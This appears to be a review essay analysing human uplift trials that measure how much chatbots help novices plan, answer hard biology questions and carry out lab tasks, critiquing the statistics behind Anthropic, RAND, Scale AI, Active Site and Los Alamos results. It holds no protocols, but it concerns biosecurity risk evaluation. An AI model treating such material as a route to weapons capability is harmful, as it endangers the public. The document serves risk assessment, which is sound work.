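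The ratios are less exact than two decimal places suggest. Anthropic reports that the control group in the Claude 4 trial averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 points. Opus 4's ratio would be about 3.2 if the true average were 20%, and 2.1 if it were 30%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so with a control average of 25%, the ratio can't exceed 4, which is below the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. Anthropic also set an alternative test based on raw scores.

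The ratio also depends on the rubric. When Deloitte updated its rubric, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, roughly halving the measured improvement. The earlier figure covered both employees and outside participants, so the rubric may not account for the whole change. Still, a model's apparent uplift can shift this much without any change in the model, so comparing ratios from trials with different rubrics is risky. With the updated figure, the three models score 1.53, 1.70 and 2.53, a steadier rise than the original results suggested.

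Anthropic attributes the difference between these results and RAND's to better models. That is probably the main reason, but the trials also differed in other ways. Anthropic removed the safeguards, so its participants lost little or no time to refusals. RAND's teams had far more time and usually included someone with biology experience. Faster searching can improve results when the deadline is tight, so the two-day limit could explain part of Anthropic's larger uplift. The time limit can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI's participants had only a few hours and gained little from GPT-4.

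### Later trials

Few developers have published trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, lists one only for Anthropic. It omits OpenAI's and Meta's 2024 trials, presumably because they involved older models.

Anthropic has since shifted its focus towards people with more training. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials, both with biologists who had doctorates. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background produce a known weapon. Its remaining question was whether the model could replace rare expert talent.

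According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, the focus changed because Anthropic already treats several of its models as significantly helpful to people with basic training, so proving it again for each new model would change little. The review also criticises the newer assessments for relying heavily on subjective judgements by a few specialists. It estimates that fewer than ten may have taken part in some of the evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

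The decision to assume that chatbots already help novices is a precaution based on more than the planning trials. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Opus 4, it said only that it could no longer rule out meaningful uplift. The largest published gain in its novice trials, from 25% to 63% (a ratio of 2.53), came from that model, which is now well behind the best available. That ratio is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model, and may well be too low.

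### Why a better plan is weak evidence of saved search

A grader who sees only the finished plan can't tell how its writer arrived at it. Suppose two people each have ten hours to write a plan for keeping their first colony of bees. One uses the web, spends eight hours searching and two writing, and scores 50%. The other has a chatbot, spends three hours searching and seven writing, and scores 70%. The chatbot saved five hours of searching, and the extra writing time produced a better plan.

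The scores could be the same if both people searched for eight hours and the chatbot turned the second person's notes into a fuller, better-organised document, in which case it saved no search. OpenAI raised a similar possibility about its own completeness scores, because models tend to write long, detailed answers, while people using the web don't always write down everything they find, even when they think it is important.

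Scoring rules can also make a small saving look large. In OpenAI's trial, anyone who missed an early step also lost the points for more advanced steps that depended on it. Suppose a beekeeping plan is scored the same way, with ten steps worth a point each and each step depending on the one before. Someone who misses only the third step scores 2 out of 10. If a chatbot supplies the missing fact, the score rises to 10, even though the chatbot may have saved only a few minutes of reading.

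RAND's geometric mean has a milder version of the same effect. In the third scenario, the team with LLM A scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, and the web-only team scored 4.25 and 3.00. The gap between the teams is 0.75 using ordinary averages (about 2.9 and 3.6) and 1.20 using geometric means (2.37 and 3.57). RAND had good reasons for penalising an unbalanced plan, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much more the web-only team had found out.

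A chatbot can also save people time without raising their scores. Anthropic's participants had up to two days, and their scores alone can't show whether anyone with the model finished early.

Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a plan without reading it closely may get a high score after almost no searching and without learning much. But a beekeeper who did this would have to do much of the missing reading and checking later, when the bees were already in the hive, so the trial would count some postponed work as work saved.

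The critical failures make the total saving even harder to estimate. The search effort for a task includes finding and correcting the mistakes that would make it fail, and none of Anthropic's participants finished doing this. Their plans show how much progress people made in two days with and without a model, but not how much longer either group would have needed to produce a working plan, or whether more time would have been enough. If novices can't recognise the remaining mistakes, a chatbot could halve the time they take to reach a score of 60% but barely shorten the search for a working plan.

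## How much better do novices answer hard biology questions with a chatbot?

Questions with known answers avoid some of the problems with written plans, because a grader only has to check whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, mostly gave novices such questions. After statistical adjustment, novices with only the web got about 5% right, and those who also had chatbots got over 17%.

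### Who took part

The researchers counted people as novices if they reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Ten novices, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, spent two months answering six sets of shorter questions, alternating between working with and without chatbots. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on two sets of long tasks. Most did one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without chatbots.

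The novices had varied backgrounds. Some had experience testing language models or writing prompts, and one person working without a chatbot mentioned past laboratory work.

Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most questions to 13 hours for the longest task. People with chatbots could compare answers from several OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, the best of which dated from mid-2025. They could also request long research reports from a Google tool, and did so on 37.5% of tasks. By the researchers' count, about 90% of chatbot users gave no sign that safeguards had made the work difficult.

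The six sets of shorter questions contain 206 questions, and only one or two people answered each. The same ten people therefore answered most of the study's questions, and ten is a very small sample of the public.

### What "4.16 times" means

The study's headline figure is 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The abstract describes this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate with chatbots. Others have repeated this description, including *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary that rounds the figure to four.

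The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy itself was about 3.5 times as high with chatbots. If the web group's true accuracy was exactly 5%, the interval corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy with chatbots, or 2.4 to 5.3 times as many right answers.

Confusing an odds ratio with a ratio of scores matters more on easier questions. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, one of the six sets, average scores were 10.4% with the web and 41.3% with chatbots. The chatbot score is about four times as high, but the odds ratio is about six if the scores are treated as success rates.

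The low scores are partly due to strict marking. In three of the sets, participants had to pick every correct statement in a list and none of the false ones. Suppose a question lists five possible reasons why a loaf came out flat and asks which are right. A home baker who judges each reason correctly 55% of the time will get the whole question right about 5% of the time (0.55^5). With 70% accuracy on each reason, that rises to about 17%.

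So a fairly modest improvement in judgement can more than triple the score. This example assumes that the five judgements are independent, and the study's overall figure also covers questions in other formats. Even so, that figure doesn't mean that chatbot users knew three and a half times as much.

Zhang and colleagues also marked these three sets more leniently, by counting how many changes it would take to correct each answer. Chatbot users needed fewer changes every time the researchers checked, so the gain was not just a result of strict marking, though strict marking may have exaggerated it.

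The gain varied widely by task. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting, novices averaged 27.7% with a chatbot and 5.1% without one. The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. On another coding task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

### Experts, and models working alone

The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with chatbots beat the experts on three. These novices averaged 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against 31.0% for experts, and 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 22.2%. Experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5% against 25.3% for the novices.

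The experts had no chatbots and much less time for each question than the novices. But extra time can't explain the whole result, because novices with only the web had as much time as those with chatbots and did far worse than the experts on the first two tests.

The researchers also put the questions directly to models, with no person involved.

| Set of questions | Novices with chatbots | Models alone |
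|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average) |

On the first two sets, novices would have scored much higher if they had copied the best model's answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the best available help from the models. That seems right, although the best model is a demanding comparison, since participants didn't know in advance which model that was. They spread their messages over many models and sent only a third to the most popular, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

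People beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short-answer questions. The researchers take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, which could also explain the result and led the researchers to stop collecting data for this set early. The set also has only 18 questions.

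The coding tasks came from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents that work through a task without a person. Every agent tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, including the one on which both groups of novices scored zero. Because an agent that can write and run code is a different tool from a chat window, this result is better evidence of what models can do than of what novices can get from them.

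The gap between models and their users can be far wider than this. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave people medical scenarios and either a chatbot or a free choice of other sources. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than those using other sources. Nature Asia reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the model sometimes misled them.

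Zhang's novices gained a lot while the medical participants gained nothing, probably partly because the medical study used older models. Zhang's participants also started with a complete written question, which they could paste straight into a chatbot. About 80% of chatbot users asked for a direct answer at least once, by the researchers' count. Someone with a real problem has to work out what to ask first, and a beginner may leave out the detail that matters. An exam removes that part of the search, so it may overstate how much a chatbot would help people in practice.

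Newer models may have narrowed the gap between what beginners achieve with a model and what the model can do alone, because beginners may no longer need to word their questions carefully. In their reanalysis of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poor prompts much better than mid-2025 models did.

### How the answers changed over time

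Participants with chatbots kept improving their half-hourly answers on most sets of tasks, while the web group's scores barely changed. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, the gap often grew as people spent longer on a task.

Foraging theory suggests one interpretation of these curves, though Zhang and colleagues do not make it. If a chatbot only made searching faster, the web group should have followed the same curve more slowly. For example, if a chatbot made searching three times as fast, a baker who took 30 minutes with one to find out why a loaf was flat should take 90 minutes with only the web. Most of the study's questions allowed 90 minutes, but in that time the web group mostly did not reach the level the chatbot group had reached at 30 minutes.

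Either the web group needed far longer than the time limit to find the answers, or they were stuck on something that more searching would not fix. Notes that participants wrote afterwards give some support to both explanations. One person without a chatbot described sifting through several irrelevant links, even after searching for specific keywords. Another found the available sources far too complex to understand, and a third watched an entire video course to learn how one piece of software worked.

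A better search engine would have helped only the first of these people, who lost time looking for sources (between patches, in foraging terms). The other two lost time working through the sources they had found (within patches).

The curves also bear on when it made sense to stop, which the rules allowed once people had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check. If the web group's answers had stopped improving, its members lost little by giving up, while chatbot users had good reason to continue.

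The web group's flat curve could have more ordinary causes, however. Under strict marking, someone who goes from three mistakes to one still scores zero, so the group may have learned more than its scores show. Its members may also have tried less hard, because after each task the researchers asked them which obstacles a chatbot might have helped them overcome. The ten people who alternated between working with and without the chatbot were asked this repeatedly, and they knew from experience how it could have helped.

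### When everyone had the key paper

Chatbots made no clear difference on the longest task, which had six parts. The web group averaged 0.582 out of 1 and the chatbot group 0.534. For this task, everyone received the key paper and had two hours to study it before starting.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper removed the chatbots' advantage. If so, the chatbots helped on other tasks mostly by helping people find sources. The web group did score much higher here than on the other tasks, and one of its members wrote that a chatbot seemed less necessary than usual because there was little information to look up. But this task gave credit for partly correct work, so a score of 58% can't be compared with 5% on a test that gave none.

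This explanation also does not fully fit what chatbot users reported elsewhere in the study. When asked what had been most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information. Explanations should help a beginner understand a difficult scientific paper, so if chatbots are good at explaining, their users should have kept some advantage even after the researchers had done the searching for everyone.

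One reason they may not have is that the researchers gave the paper to the participants but not to the chatbots, which had to find suitable literature themselves. A chatbot working from different literature could give sound advice that didn't fit the paper.

Refusals could also have hidden a benefit. When the researchers tested four models on this task without a person, two refused most or all of the requests.

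The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions. That section accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the final part, so they marked participants on the other seven. Models working alone were marked on all ten, which makes their scores hard to compare with people's. The omission is a weaker explanation for why the two groups of people scored alike, because both had the same incomplete instructions.

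Only about 15 people did this task, seven or eight in each group, and the results differed from part to part. The groups tied on the first part, chatbot users did significantly better on the fourth, and the web group did better on the second, third and fifth. Overall, the chatbot group's scores fell slightly over time, which happened on no other set. Misleading advice or chance might produce that pattern, but a shortage of things to search for would not obviously do so.

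Nobody did the task without the paper, so there is no direct way to tell how much difference it made.

### What people valued, and what improved their answers

Only 12% of chatbot users rated error detection as the most useful kind of help. But when Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify participants' responses, correction of major errors was among the clearest differences between the groups. Chatbot access raised the share of responses containing such a correction by an estimated 37 percentage points and the share listing sources by 16 points. It had no significant effect on how often people explained their own reasoning or did their own research. The researchers suggest that catching errors may account for more of the improvement than providing explanations or finding information.

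This would be an important finding about search effort, because checking is the part of a search that a chatbot seemed most likely to make harder. But the evidence is weak. The interval around the 37 points runs from about 6 to 67. Chatbot users also wrote longer responses, which gave them more room to mention a correction. And the analysis compares the two groups' responses without testing whether responses with corrections scored better.

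About 83% of chatbot users said at least once that they had checked a model's output, and 52% were unsure at some point which model to believe. The researchers describe these as shares of participants, but the published percentages can't be shares of 57 people. They fit a total of 77, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each set of tasks.

Checking the models' answers may have lowered some people's scores. Zhang and colleagues report that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which makes sense where the model is usually right and the person has little basis for overruling it. But deferring would be a bad habit to carry over to questions the model gets wrong.

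The estimated share of responses that expressed frustration was 39 percentage points higher with chatbots than without them. The researchers tentatively attribute this to long, hard-to-read answers and occasional failures, and they infer that models don't necessarily make tasks feel easier. But in their own data, people with chatbots rated the tasks as less difficult than people without them did. Perhaps chatbot users found the questions easier but were frustrated by the chatbots.

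Both groups were overconfident. When people said they were 100% sure of an answer, chatbot users were right about 45% of the time and web users about 35%. But chatbot users were much more likely to be very sure, so they could still make more confident mistakes. For example, if they were certain of 60 answers in every 100 and web users of 20, these accuracy rates would leave chatbot users certain of 33 wrong answers and web users of 13, and extra time is least likely to correct mistakes of this kind.

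## Do the savings carry over to laboratory work?

The savings carried over only in part with the models of 2025. In the one large laboratory trial, novices with chatbots were more likely to start tasks and got further in them than novices without, but no more of them finished the main sequence. Wrong advice seems to explain many of the failures. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the result may already be out of date.

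### What the novices had to find out

Hong and colleagues ran their eight-week trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. But about four fifths of participants were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so most of them probably knew more science than the average person.

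The trial had five tasks: a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, three core tasks (cell culture, assembly and production) and a measurement task. The core tasks resembled laboratory work that has both beneficial and dangerous uses. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that they never formed a complete project.

Much of the work was searching, because the researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and taught them nothing about the equipment except safety. Participants also had to pick the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

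Nobody could ask another person for help. Both groups could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals were probably less of a problem than in RAND's planning exercise.

### Success on each task

Four people who used models and five who used only the web completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a short summary of the trial, gives the success rate for each task. The ratios come from the full paper.

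| Task | Web only | Web and models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks but worse on the core sequence as a whole. This mismatch is probably due to chance, because only nine people completed the sequence. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

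Those nine also seem to have been unusually capable. If success on the assembly task had been unrelated to success on the production task, about two people in each group would have passed both. At least four in one group and five in the other did, so the same people tended to do well on both tasks. With so few such people, an uneven split between the groups is quite likely.

People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, close to the apparent effect of having the models (about 1.8 times the odds). Previous experience of biology or of chatbots did not predict success. However, only 127 people took the reasoning test, and they took it at the end of the trial.

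The strongest evidence that the models helped came from cell culture, where the success rate was about 14 percentage points higher with models, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). This comparison could be biased because it leaves out people who gave up, although the two groups lost similar numbers (13 and 12).

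Both p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double both figures. They also didn't correct for testing several tasks, because they reasoned that each task measures a separate skill. The cell culture result is therefore suggestive, and a repeat of the trial could easily find a smaller difference.

### How much time the models saved

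Models saved about six days on the cell culture task. Participants took an average of 33.3 days with models and 39.3 without, counting anyone who never succeeded as 53 days. The 95% interval for the saving is one to eleven days. Participants attended about four four-hour sessions every six calendar days, so the saving amounts to roughly 16 hours in the laboratory.

Half of the group with models had succeeded by day 31, but the web group did not reach half until day 45, a gap of two weeks. This gap is less reliable than the six-day average, because only 55% of the web group succeeded at all.

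The six days saved depend on the number of failed attempts as well as on search time. Among people who succeeded, the median number of attempts was three with models and four without. Living cells take time to grow, so each failed attempt can add several days. Advice that prevents a failure saves those days, even if it takes as long to find as bad advice would.

The models may also have made the warm-up quicker. Half of the people with models had passed it by about day two, compared with day three for the web group. On the assembly, production and measurement tasks, the average differences were less than a day and a half and could easily be due to chance.

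### The pooled estimate

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five. They used a Bayesian model, a statistical method that starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. They assumed that chatbots affect the five tasks in related but not identical ways, so results from the other tasks could help estimate the effect on a task with few successes. The model also accounts for differences in participants' ability.

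The analysis estimated that chatbots would multiply success on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% chance of being in that range. There is an 85.5% chance, by the same analysis, that the chatbots helped at all. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

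Including the easier tasks changes the best guess from a small loss to a modest gain. This seems a reasonable way to use the data, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the low completion rates, and five tasks are a small basis for predicting a sixth. Three other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

Hong and colleagues think the upper limit probably rules out effects larger than about 2.6 times. This is useful evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but the limit may be low partly because the web group often succeeded. Since 55% of that group succeeded at cell culture, the ratio for that task couldn't exceed 1.8 even if everyone with a chatbot succeeded. For the warm-up, the ceiling is about 1.3. Tasks that are hard for people with only the web leave more room for a large ratio, but the trial has the least data on those tasks.

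### Starting sooner and getting further

The models' benefits are clearer in the early stages. Of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached 21. The exception was the very last step of the assembly task. Depending on the task, the researchers put the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%. (Active Site's summary counts 16 steps out of 17.)

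The 21 out of 22 steps are not separate tests, because people generally had to pass one step to reach the next, so a group that gets ahead at the start tends to stay ahead. Suppose 60 students in one pottery class and 50 in another begin a bowl, and each class then loses a fifth of its remaining students at every stage. The first class will be ahead at every stage, even though its only advantage was that more of its students began.

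Much of the searching also came at the start, when participants had to choose an approach and work out what it required before starting bench work. Hong and colleagues describe this as a barrier that kept some people from beginning meaningful work, and a larger share of participants with models than without them got past it. In foraging terms, the models may have reduced the effort needed to reach the first useful source, though this is an interpretation.

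The computer records fit this interpretation. People with models made fewer web searches than the web group. They sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, or about one every ten minutes, and spent more time with the models than on any single website.

People who had the leading chatbots still watched a lot of video, probably because it shows things that are hard to put into words, such as how to hold a tool or what a healthy sample looks like. In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as a helpful source more often than anything else, including any single model. Participants could choose among several models, though, which may have lowered the count for each one.

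On the assembly task, people with chatbot access submitted their first request for materials sooner than the web group, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. A faster search may save nothing if it leads to the wrong choice, because the person finds out only when the experiment fails. The chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often got specifics wrong for the assembly task, and a novice had little chance of noticing.

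Some people hardly used the models and others used them constantly, but heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which does not rule out a real benefit. Two fifths of the group never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret photographs.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people who had the models came to think they were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves or would save them.

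### What forecasters expected

Most people who made predictions before the results came out expected the models to help much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The respondents were 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

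| Median forecast | Web only | Web and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected the smallest relative benefit from the models, a one-third increase in successes, while the superforecasters expected successes to double. These comparisons are rough because there were only 17 virologists.

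Hong and colleagues were also too optimistic. In the web group, 55% succeeded at cell culture, close to the expected 53%. But the researchers had expected 58.5% of that group to pass the assembly task and 42% to pass the production task, and only 18% and 12% did. This shortfall is why the trial had so little statistical power.

Forecasters should therefore change their minds only somewhat when such a trial fails to find uplift, and that is roughly what they did. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

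The web group's low success rate gives future studies a baseline, according to one of the trial's researchers. In the essay published by METR, the researcher says that experts had disagreed about how well novices would do without AI.

The forecasters also predicted the results if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%, a surprisingly narrow range given how fast the models are changing and how wrong the first forecasts had been.

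### Where the failures happened

Success rates were low either because novices lacked the skill to carry out good advice from the models or because the advice was wrong. Better models might change little if skill was the problem, but could change a lot if the advice was.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, tried to separate the two by re-examining the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the group with models. They focused on the assembly task, in which people had to choose a combination of materials and a method using only a computer, then do the work by hand.

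The original figures seemed to show that people lacked laboratory skill. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials, and the researchers counted 56 of these requests as correct. Only 12 people then succeeded, which suggests that most of those with the right materials failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right, and still got full credit for choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at what people used in their last attempt.

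| Stage of the assembly task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used a workable combination | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

More than half of the people who requested materials therefore had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% success rate from the original count (12 of 56).

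Rodriguez and colleagues say that hands-on success "could be as high as" 41%, and they are right to be cautious. People who ended up with a workable plan may also have been more careful or more capable at the bench, and the others might have failed even with the right plan. If all 60 people had used workable plans and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have passed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high.

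The reanalysis also covers only the group with models. The web group may have made just as many planning mistakes, and its count of correct requests may be inflated in the same way. Without the same analysis of that group, nobody can tell whether the chatbots led to better or worse planning than the web alone. A wrong plan was not always the chatbot's fault, since a participant could have left out an important detail or ignored good advice.

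Even so, the findings weaken the argument that the trial proved hands-on skill is the main barrier. Much of the failure happened before anyone touched the equipment, while people were finding, understanding and checking information. A tool that helps people search could help with that part if its answers are correct.

Newer models seem to get more of those answers right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. That prediction is plausible, but it is based on the quality of the models' advice, and the trial showed that people's results can fall far short of what models can do on paper.

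### Other laboratory studies

The other published evidence is much more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had never done this kind of work. Five could use only the web, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. They had two attempts at a routine three-day task.

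Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had completed the task, and tests confirmed that three with ChatGPT and two without it had made the intended product. If ChatGPT had no effect, a gap as large as the one on the first attempt would occur by chance about half the time.

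The researchers also gave anyone who got stuck brief expert help, which a person working alone would not have. Helping was reasonable in a pilot meant to find problems with the method, but it probably raised the success rate in both groups and may have narrowed the gap between them.

The researchers' observations are more informative than the scores. In early sessions, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it often told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Users of o1 no longer had this problem, but they complained that its answers were so long that reading them slowed the work down. They spent less time finding sources, but some of the time they saved went to reading the chatbot's answers.

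The Los Alamos researchers recommend using tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because easier tasks leave little room for improvement. Very hard tasks work well if the model helps a great deal, since a rise from 0% to 30% is easy to detect. But Active Site's experience shows the risk of using them. If the model helps only modestly, nearly everyone in both groups fails, and researchers can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

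The UK government has also done laboratory studies with novices but has published few details. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) said that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The report gave no number of participants, success rate or comparison group for this finding, and the institute said it aimed to publish more.

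Without a comparison group, we cannot know how many of those novices would have succeeded with the web alone. Over half of Active Site's web group managed cell culture. The link between chatbot use and success is also hard to interpret, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better, and people who get further have more to ask about. Hong and colleagues found no clear link.

The report also gives a much more precise figure for writing protocols. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the web (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this measures writing instructions rather than following them, it belongs with the results from written plans and is not the institute's estimate of uplift in the laboratory.

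As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested novices in a laboratory with 2026 models. The closest new evidence comes from tests of the models alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which an AI agent must interpret raw data from routine experiments, including failed ones and ambiguous images. Progress on these tasks would matter to a novice who can't tell why an experiment went wrong. But a test without human participants can't show whether a novice would photograph the right thing, ask the right question or be able to carry out the advice.

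Active Site's trial may misjudge the effect of AI outside the laboratory, even for the models it tested. The METR essay suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and that other companies may build tools that make the same models more useful. Either would make the trial's estimate too low. But Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project, so succeeding in the trial was easier than completing a whole project would be, with or without a chatbot.

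### How high is the tacit-knowledge barrier?

These results bear on the dispute about tacit knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley and others argue that written instructions leave out much of what makes laboratory work succeed, so making information easier to find does not make many more people capable of the work. The Los Alamos researchers likewise say that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person.

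Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), reply that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They think a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a long procedure correctly and recognise common failures in weeks to months. The judgement needed to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, they say, takes years and usually a mentor.

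They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think policymakers rely too heavily on people's lack of basic skills. As evidence, they note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that about 7,500 students enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year, and that amateurs work in community laboratories and at home.

Those figures show that many people can learn basic laboratory skills, but not that they can learn them alone. Students have teachers, classmates and years of practice, and competition teams usually have mentors.

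Active Site's trial is better evidence on this point, because nobody taught the participants. Half of the web group had passed the warm-up by about day three and had succeeded at cell culture by day 45, which fits the estimate that such skills take weeks to learn without supervision. Over half of the novices with only the web eventually succeeded at cell culture, even though people have often assumed that it depends on tacit knowledge from a mentor because it requires clean technique and judging whether cells are healthy.

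The same trial gives the other side some support. Of the 29 people with access to models who used a workable plan for the assembly task, 17 still failed. Many probably failed for lack of skill, though some may have had bad luck or wrong advice about a later step. The preference for video over chatbots also suggests that some of what novices needed was hard to get from text.

Chatbots might convey some of this knowledge in other ways. Jia and colleagues distinguish physical skill, such as muscle memory, from expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. People still have to practise to gain the physical skill, but a chatbot may be able to supply the unwritten judgement. The UK AI Security Institute found that in mid-2025 models began to outperform experts at answering novices' questions about photographs of their experiments. If novices learn to send such photographs,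 a chatbot could do part of the job of a mentor who watches them work.

None of these trials tests the tacit knowledge that is spread across a team, because the participants worked alone.

The two sides disagree more about which skills a dangerous project would need than about how long basic skills take to learn. Jia and colleagues argue that a dangerous outcome may not require expert judgement. Ouagrham-Gormley gives more weight to the unplanned problems that arise when people move a procedure to a new laboratory, which call for judgement. A trial with harmless materials can measure how quickly novices learn a technique, but not how often a real project would depend on an expert.

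Repeating Active Site's trial with current models would at least show how much of the failure came from bad advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle on the assembly task, the success rate should rise well above 16%. If most participants used workable plans and still failed in the lab, there would be much stronger evidence that lack of skill is a barrier.

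## How do novices and experts differ in how they search and what they gain?

Experts search their own subjects faster and more successfully than novices, so a chatbot can save them less search effort. But experts are better at asking the right question and noticing a wrong answer, which may let them get more out of a chatbot. No published trial settles which group gains more.

### How experts search the web

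Most research on how experts search predates chatbots. *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior* (White, Dumais and Teevan, 2009) used logs of real searches to compare experts and non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science. According to the summary in *Lessons from the Journey* (Eickhoff, Teevan and colleagues), experts succeeded more often in their own subject, came across a wider range of websites and spent less time on each page. They also went back more often to an earlier page, such as a list of search results, and tried a different link.

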